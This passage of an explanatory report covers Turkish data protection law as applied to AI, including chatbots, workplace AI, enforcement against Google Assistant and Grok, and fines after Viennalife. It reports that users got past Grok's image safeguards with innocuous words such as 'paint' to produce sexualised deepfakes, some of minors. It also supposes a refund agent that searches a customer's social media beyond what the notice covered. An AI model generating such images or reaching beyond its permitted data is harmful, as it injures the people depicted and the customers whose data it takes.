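- **Answering.** If a customer asks where her sofa is, the retailer can rely on its contract with her. For a visitor who has not bought anything, legitimate interest is a better fit.
- **Personalising.** The retailer does not need to analyse old chats for product suggestions in order to answer a question. It would have to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the customer's rights, or ask for consent.
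- **Retraining.** The retailer could rely on separate consent or use chats that it can prove are anonymous. The simplest solution is to switch this use off, in its own settings and in its contract with the American company.

The customer must be able to refuse suggestions and retraining and still get an answer about her sofa. The Authority took the same position in January 2026 on an app that used a single request to ask permission for both order updates and marketing notifications. Ünsal Özden, Akman and colleagues (2026) report in *Kişisel Verilerin Korunması Bülteni* that the Authority called for a separate choice for each purpose.

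If the customer writes that a mattress gave her a rash, the retailer can no longer rely on the contract, because a contract is not a legal basis for processing health data under Article 6. The retailer might argue that it needs the information to deal with her legal claim. It would be safer for the bot not to ask about health and to pass such complaints to an employee.

Before the chat starts, the notice should tell the customer that she is talking to an AI system. It should state each purpose and its legal basis, name the American company as a recipient, and give the other information Article 10 requires. Any request for consent must be in a separate text. This last point is more than advice, because under a principle decision published on 24 March 2026, controllers must keep notices and consent texts separate and may face proceedings under Article 18 if they do not.

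In another principle decision, in February 2026, the Board told companies to stop letting shoppers use someone else's loyalty card or telephone number without verification, and gave them six months to comply. The decision concerned purchases, but it also affects the bot's design because it relied partly on the general security duty in Article 12. A bot that reveals an order history to anyone who types in a telephone number would have much the same weakness.

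Every message goes to the United States, so the retailer also needs a transfer mechanism, which in practice is the Board's standard contract. A small retailer may struggle to persuade a large supplier to sign it, because neither party can change the text.

Suppose the bot refuses the customer a refund. If it only repeated a rule that applies to every buyer, it hardly analysed her data, so the right to object probably does not help her. If it refused because her purchase history marked her as someone who returns too many goods, and no employee was involved, she can object to the retailer under Article 11. According to Yeni Akit's *Sözlü cevap yeterli olmayacak! KVKK’dan başvurulara yeni düzenleme* (2026), the Authority announced in October 2026 that controllers must give the outcome in writing or electronically, so a spoken answer from a voice bot would not be enough.

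If the reply is inadequate, she can complain to the Board, which can order the retailer to correct unlawful processing. Consumer law governs the dispute over the money, but her objection may still lead an employee to look at the case and may reveal why the bot refused.

### Staff who use AI without approval

The retailer in this example chose its chatbot, but in many workplaces employees choose the tools themselves, and management may not know. The Authority dealt with this in its document on generative AI in the workplace, *İş Yerlerinde Üretken Yapay Zekâ Araçlarının Kullanımı*, which it dated February 2026 and published on 5 March. The document covers tools that third parties offer to the public, such as chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools.

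The Authority uses the term "shadow AI" for employees' use of generative AI tools without their employer's knowledge, approval or control. It says employees use the tools to save time and do better work, and because they are easy to use and cost little or nothing. It adds that a missing or unclear employer policy also contributes. The Authority compares shadow AI with "shadow IT", such as storing work files in a personal cloud account, but considers shadow AI riskier because the tools also produce content and can influence decisions.

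It identifies six kinds of risk:

- the organisation cannot later establish which data a tool used or why it produced a result;
- wrong or biased outputs lead to bad decisions;
- source code, designs and trade secrets leave the organisation;
- unchecked content damages its reputation;
- personal devices and insecure connections give attackers more ways in;
- personal data reach people who should not have them, possibly through the tool's answers to other users.

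The Authority does not recommend completely banning generative AI at work, because it expects employees to keep using it in secret. It proposes a written policy on which tools staff may use, for what purposes and with what information. It notes that some organisations let staff use these tools, for example, to develop ideas, improve the wording of a text and summarise material from the internet, provided that no personal or confidential data are involved. The same organisations' policies may prohibit using the tools with customer files, personnel data and internal correspondence.

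The Authority repeats its 2025 advice to leave identifying details out of prompts. It says employees should use outputs to support a decision, not as its basis, because people tend to trust automated results too readily. Employers should train staff and give them a way to report problems. They can also restrict generative AI use to approved tools, company devices and certain roles, and consider blocking outside platforms on their networks.

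Those blocks are in some tension with the argument against bans. An employer that blocks every popular chatbot and offers a poor substitute will probably push staff into using chatbots on their own phones, and the Authority notes that shadow IT can arise when employees find the approved tools inadequate. The controls are more likely to work if the approved tool is good enough that staff want to use it.

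The Authority does not explain in the document when pasting a customer file into a chatbot amounts to a data breach that the employer must report. It also does not discuss how far an employer may read employees' prompts to enforce its policy, although reading them is itself processing of personal data. According to Chambers, the Authority generally allows employers to monitor work devices if they inform employees in advance, have a legitimate purpose and act proportionately. By that standard, an employer can more easily justify logging which tools staff use than copying everything they type.

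### AI agents

A week later, on 12 March 2026, the Authority published a document on agentic AI (Esin, 2026, *The Turkish DPA Published A Guideline On Agentic AI Systems*). These systems assess their surroundings, plan and act with some autonomy to reach a goal. According to Ünsal Özden and colleagues, the Authority sees possible uses in research, customer service, financial analysis, healthcare and incident response.

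Agents make it particularly hard to follow the rule that a controller must specify its purpose. Chambers note that an agent may bring in datasets nobody foresaw or reuse data from one task in another. If the Bursa retailer replaced its chatbot with an agent that settles refunds, the agent might consult delivery records and then search the customer's social media for pictures of the sofa. The purpose would be the same, but the notice given to the customer would not have mentioned the search, and the search might well be disproportionate.

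The Authority mainly calls for human oversight in proportion to the system's autonomy. It also wants controllers to monitor how agents use data, make the agents' behaviour and exchanges with each other traceable, and divide responsibility clearly between developer and deployer. Traceability helps to find out afterwards what went wrong, but to prevent the search, the retailer would have to restrict which sources the agent can open. Responsibility is hardest to assign when several companies' agents work together, because the step that caused the harm may not have been any single company's decision.

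### Bilir's call for an AI law

On 30 November 2026, at a conference at Kastamonu University, Bilir again called for legislation specific to AI, Haberler reported. Parliament's research commission on AI had recommended such a law and a dedicated authority in February 2026. The government's medium-term programme had aimed to align Turkish legislation with the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, in the third quarter of 2026, which ended two months before Bilir spoke.

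A law could add legal grounds, which no guide can do. Parliament could permit developers, under set conditions, to train on scraped data that include some health or religious information, or it could clearly prohibit this. It could also decide what a developer must do when someone asks to have their data erased from a trained model. Parliament could make these changes by amending the Law, without a separate AI act.

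Other problems lie outside data protection. A diagnostic system that gives doctors bad advice can harm patients even if its developer handled every record lawfully. An AI law could require testing before such a system goes on sale and place duties on developers who never process personal data. The AI bill of June 2024 already contains some duties of this kind. The commission also suggested labels for AI-generated content, safeguards for high-risk uses in particular sectors, and "sandboxes" in which companies test products under supervision.

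A law would also have to specify who supervises AI. Several bodies now share the work, including the banking and telecommunications regulators, the Authority, and two directorates that presidential decrees created in late 2025, one in the industry ministry and one for AI in the public sector. The dedicated authority the commission recommends could take over part of this work. But the Bursa retailer's chatbot would still process personal data, so parliament would have to decide which authority handles a complaint about it.

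## How has the Authority enforced the law against AI systems?

On 11 February 2026 the Authority announced that the Board had opened two investigations on its own initiative, one into Google's voice assistant, Google Assistant, and the other into Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI developed and integrated into the social network X. Neither had led to a published decision by early December. The Constitutional Court's Viennalife decision has since cast doubt on whether the Board could fine either company for the conduct it is investigating.

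### Google Assistant

Google Assistant is supposed to record a request only after it detects a phrase such as "Hey Google". According to Ceyhan (2026), in *Quick Read*, the Authority acted on reports that the assistant sometimes activates by accident and records private conversations without consent. There are also allegations that these recordings may be used for purposes such as targeted advertising. The Board is examining whether Google LLC took adequate technical and organisational measures and processed the data lawfully.

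Accidental recordings are hard to fit into the Law's legal bases. When someone asks the assistant for the weather, Google can argue that it needs the recording to provide the service. When the assistant activates by mistake, nobody has requested a service, and a guest in the room may never have accepted Google's terms. Google might have a legitimate interest in keeping a few seconds of sound until it detects the error, but that interest would hardly cover using the recording for advertising. If people in the room were discussing an illness, the recording contains health data, for which legitimate interest is not a legal basis.

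The investigation depends largely on facts that Google holds, such as how often the assistant activates by accident, how long the recordings last and what happens to them. Article 15 of the Law gives a controller fifteen days to send the Board any information it requests, and requires the controller to allow an on-site inspection if necessary. It also gives the Board sixty days to answer a complaint, but sets no deadline for an investigation the Board opens itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Authority opened an ex officio investigation into Google* (2026) lists no step after the announcement.

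### Grok

The Board is investigating X's Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, and Grok's developer, X.AI Corporation, over Grok. Law firms give different grounds for the investigation. Gün + Partners' *Türkiye'de Kişisel Verilerin Korunması ve Gizlilik Hukuku Önemli Gelişmeler ve Öngörüler 2026* (2026) describes it as concerning the use of people's data to train the model without enough transparency or a proper way to opt out. Ceyhan says it concerns explicit images and videos, some involving minors, that users made with Grok and circulated without the consent of the people shown.

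PILC's *Turkish Data Protection Authority Launches Ex Officio Investigation into Grok AI* paraphrases the announcement most closely and links to the original. It gives two suspicions: that the companies did not take the necessary technical and administrative measures while developing and deploying Grok, and that they may have processed personal data in breach of the Law. It does not mention training or an opt-out. The images seem to have prompted the case, since both PILC and Ceyhan connect it to the European Commission's investigation of the same content. Gün + Partners' description is therefore too narrow, although the Board could still examine training, because "development" is broad enough to include it.

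Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Authority opened an ex officio investigation* (2026) still lists the Grok case as under deliberation. Other regulators opened similar cases at about the same time. Britain's information commissioner, the ICO (2026), announced investigations of X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI LLC on 3 February, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company on 17 February.

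### Canada's findings on Grok

Canada's privacy commissioner opened a case on 15 January 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the findings on 11 June in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is the country's privacy law for businesses. In late December 2025, xAI had introduced a button that let users edit images on X, including other people's. Users soon found that harmless-looking words such as "paint" could get past the safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised deepfakes between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 images of children. The Commissioner did not endorse a precise number.

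The companies argued that users were responsible, because users wrote the prompts and decided what to make. The Commissioner held the companies responsible because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. They had to make sure that the people shown had consented, but had no process for doing so. The Commissioner also found that producing such images was not an appropriate purpose and that the safeguards were insufficient. xAI's own privacy assessment had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. After the companies learned of the problem, they took more than ten days to introduce the main technical fixes.

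Much of this reasoning would also apply in Türkiye. The Authority's deepfake note treats a fake image of a real person as personal data, and its 2025 guide looks at who actually controls the processing. The companies also told the Commissioner that people used the tool for personal and artistic purposes. Article 28 of the Law exempts both, unless a personal user discloses the data to others or an artistic use violates privacy or personal rights. A user who posts a fake nude of a classmate on X would probably qualify for neither exemption.

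The Commissioner readily treated the deepfakes as sensitive information, but that step would be harder under the Law, which has a closed list of special categories. The list includes data on "sexual life", and X could argue that an invented scene reveals nothing about anyone's sexual life. Even if the Board accepted this argument, the companies would still need a legal basis under Article 5, and it is difficult to see which one they could use.

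In the Canadian case, the Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused but agreed to other measures, such as annual independent audits. X said that its changes had cut violations by about half, but the starting number was unclear. The Commissioner therefore recorded the complaint as well-founded and not resolved. The Board could go further and order that the processing stop, but it has not announced such an order against Grok.

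### Children's data on six platforms

On 20 February, nine days after the AI announcements, the Authority said it was also reviewing how TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, X and Discord handle children's data, according to Reuters' *Turkey reviews six online platforms for children's data-processing practices* (2026). The Board is examining the platforms' safety measures too. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *Türkiye launches probe into major social media platforms over child data safety* that the Authority based the review on the "best interests of the child".

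This inquiry concerns social media, not AI products, but it could overlap with the Grok case because both involve X, and a child's photograph on X can be used to make a deepfake. Safeguards that apply only when a child opens an account would not protect a child whose parents posted the photograph.

### Biometric attendance checks

The Board's principle decision of 29 April 2026 (No. 2026/921) restricts the use of biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial measurements, to record when employees arrive and leave. Gün + Partners explain that the decision relies on the general principles of the Law and the limits on special categories of data. It affects face recognition, one of the most common uses of AI in workplaces, although it is not specifically about AI.

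An employer has to pass two tests, the first of which is to meet one of the conditions in Article 6. Consent is a weak basis, because an employee who depends on the job may not feel free to refuse. The Law also allows processing that is necessary to meet legal obligations in employment. Employers do have to record working hours, but that obligation doesn't require them to use fingerprints.

The second test is proportionality under Article 4. An entry card or a personal code can record the same hours without a body measurement. Bilir made the same argument about gyms that take fingerprints at the door. Unlike a face, a card can also be replaced if it is stolen. Biometric systems do have the advantage of stopping employees from using a late colleague's card, but a supervisor or an occasional check can deal with that while intruding much less on privacy.

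Face recognition turns an image of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with a stored template. An attendance terminal that does this uses biometric data, just as a fingerprint reader does. Ordinary security camera footage is personal data, but it does not need a condition under Article 6 merely because it shows faces. It becomes biometric data only if software uses it to identify people by their features. If the employer later adds software that recognises employees in the footage and logs their hours, it has created a biometric attendance system, even without a new device.

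The decision concerns attendance, so it does not settle every use of face recognition at work. For example, a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens has a better argument for checking faces at one door than an office does at its main entrance. The laboratory would still have to meet a condition in Article 6 and show that a card and code would not be enough.

### How large are the fines?

Most of the Board's fines have little to do with AI. According to the annual report that Gün + Partners cite, the Board fined 876 controllers a total of TRY 352,510,494 in 2025 (about €6.4 million at the exchange rate of early December 2026), an average of about TRY 402,000 each. Most of the fines were for failing to register or to submit the required notifications.

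Registration failures are comparatively easy to find. The Board monitors what companies in Türkiye declare to the tax offices and the Social Security Institution, and it does not have to warn a company before fining it for failing to register. Foreign companies that target people in Türkiye and process those people's data for their own purposes must register, whatever their size, and appoint a representative. If a foreign chatbot provider has not registered, this may be the simplest breach to prove, because the registry is public and the Board does not need to understand how the model works.

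Security cases need more work. Controllers reported 328 data breaches to the Authority in 2025. By the end of the year, it had concluded 105 of these cases and was still examining the other 223. Investigating an AI model is likely to be harder than most of these cases, because the Board has to establish how the system behaves as well as what went wrong in one incident.

In 2026, the fine for a security breach ranges from TRY 256,357 to TRY 17,092,242. The GDPR allows much larger fines. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB veri kurumundan Google'a 403 milyon avro ceza* reports that Ireland's regulator fined Google €403 million in September 2026 for how it processed users' location data. That is about 1,300 times the Turkish maximum and more than 60 times the total the Board imposed on all controllers in 2025. However, the fine came more than six years after the period under investigation, which ended in February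 2020.

The Board's publicised fines against individual companies can be well above its average. DonanımHaber's *Milyonlarca kişiyi ilgilendiren emsal karar* reports a TRY 1 million fine on a savings finance company that sent marketing messages without explicit consent. The company was at fault for using people's data without a valid legal basis, not for being hacked. Breaches of this type have become difficult to fine since Viennalife.

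### The Viennalife decision

Viennalife is a pension and life insurance company. The Board fined it under the duty to prevent unlawful processing. The company then brought an individual application, which asks the Constitutional Court to decide whether a public authority has violated the applicant's constitutional rights. The application number dates from 2020, when challenges to the Board's fines still went to the criminal judgeships of peace. The Court decided the case on 27 January 2026, and the Official Gazette published the decision on 16 June.

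The Court found a violation of the principle that there can be no offence or punishment without a law. Under this principle, people must be able to tell from a statute which conduct is punishable and what the penalty is. In Türkiye it also covers administrative fines. Gün + Partners read the decision as indicating that the Law does not contain the basis on which the Authority has been imposing these fines.

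Because Article 18 has no fine for unlawful processing as such, the Board had treated it as a failure of the security duties in Article 12. Article 12 gives this view some support because it expressly mentions unlawful processing, but the reasoning makes almost any breach of the Law a security breach. It also upsets the scale of penalties that parliament chose. Failure to inform people has its own fine, with a maximum one tenth as high as the maximum for security breaches. If processing without proper notice is unlawful, and all unlawful processing is a security failure, the Board could always avoid the lower maximum by treating a failure to inform as a security breach.

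An individual application concerns one applicant's rights, so the Court left Articles 12 and 18 in force. It did not rule that Viennalife's processing was lawful, and its decision does not automatically cancel fines that other companies have already paid. Companies with pending challenges can still cite the decision, and the administrative courts that now hear new cases will find it hard to ignore.

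It is less clear how far the reasoning extends. On a narrow reading, it affects only fines for processing that the controller chose to carry out, such as sending messages without consent. The Board could still fine a company whose weak passwords let a hacker copy its customer database, because preventing unauthorised access is a security duty in the ordinary sense. On a broader reading, "necessary measures" is too vague a standard for any fine unless a statute or regulation specifies the measures. The narrow reading better fits the violation the Court found, because that violation concerned the duty to prevent unlawful processing.

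The Authority has continued to publicise fines for poor security. On 19 August, Sputnik Türkiye's *KVKK'den kişisel verileri koruyamayan şirkete ceza* (2026) reported a fine against a manufacturer of automotive, security and electronic systems that had not taken the necessary measures. This suggests the Authority does not accept the broader reading, although the Board may have decided the case before June.

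Parliament could solve the problem by adding separate fines for breaches of Articles 4, 5 and 6, perhaps through the government's draft revision of the Law. The Authority might also try to define the required measures in a regulation. The Misdemeanours Law lets the administration fill in the details of an offence if a statute sets out its framework, but only a statute can set the penalty. It is uncertain whether Article 12, as now worded, provides enough of a framework.

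### Could the Board fine Google or X?

A fine for the main allegations in the Google and Grok cases would probably depend on the same provisions as the fine on Viennalife, because both cases concern unlawful processing rather than unauthorised access. The central complaint in the Google case is that the assistant recorded people without a legal basis. In the Grok case, the system produced the images in its normal operation, at a user's request.

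The Board's best response would be to focus on the technical measures that were missing. It could argue that Google failed to test for accidental activation, or that xAI released an image editor with filters that users could easily avoid. These failures look more like security breaches than a mistaken choice of legal basis does. But the measures would still be meant to prevent unlawful processing, so Google or X could cite Viennalife in reply.

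The other offences in Article 18 avoid this problem, but each covers only part of what the Board is investigating.

| Offence | Fine in 2026 | Use against Google or X |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to inform people | About TRY 85,000 to 1.7 million | Possible if notices did not cover accidental recordings or image editing |
| Breach of the security duties | TRY 256,357 to 17,092,242 | Covers the main allegations, but open to challenge after Viennalife |
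| Failure to register | TRY 341,809 to 17,092,242 | Only if a company that had to register did not |
| Disobeying a Board decision | TRY 427,263 to 17,092,242 | Only after an order that the company ignores |

The Board's safest route is probably to order a company to take specific steps and fine it if it does not comply. For example, the Board could tell Google to delete accidental recordings, or tell X and xAI to block sexualised images of real people. The offence would be clear because the company would know exactly what it had to do. Principle decisions are more useful for the same reason, provided that the courts accept fines for disobeying them. An employer that installs face recognition terminals after the April decision can hardly claim that it had no warning.

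An order works less well as a punishment. If X fixed Grok within the thirty days that Article 15 allows, it would owe no fine for disobeying the order, no matter how many images Grok had already produced.
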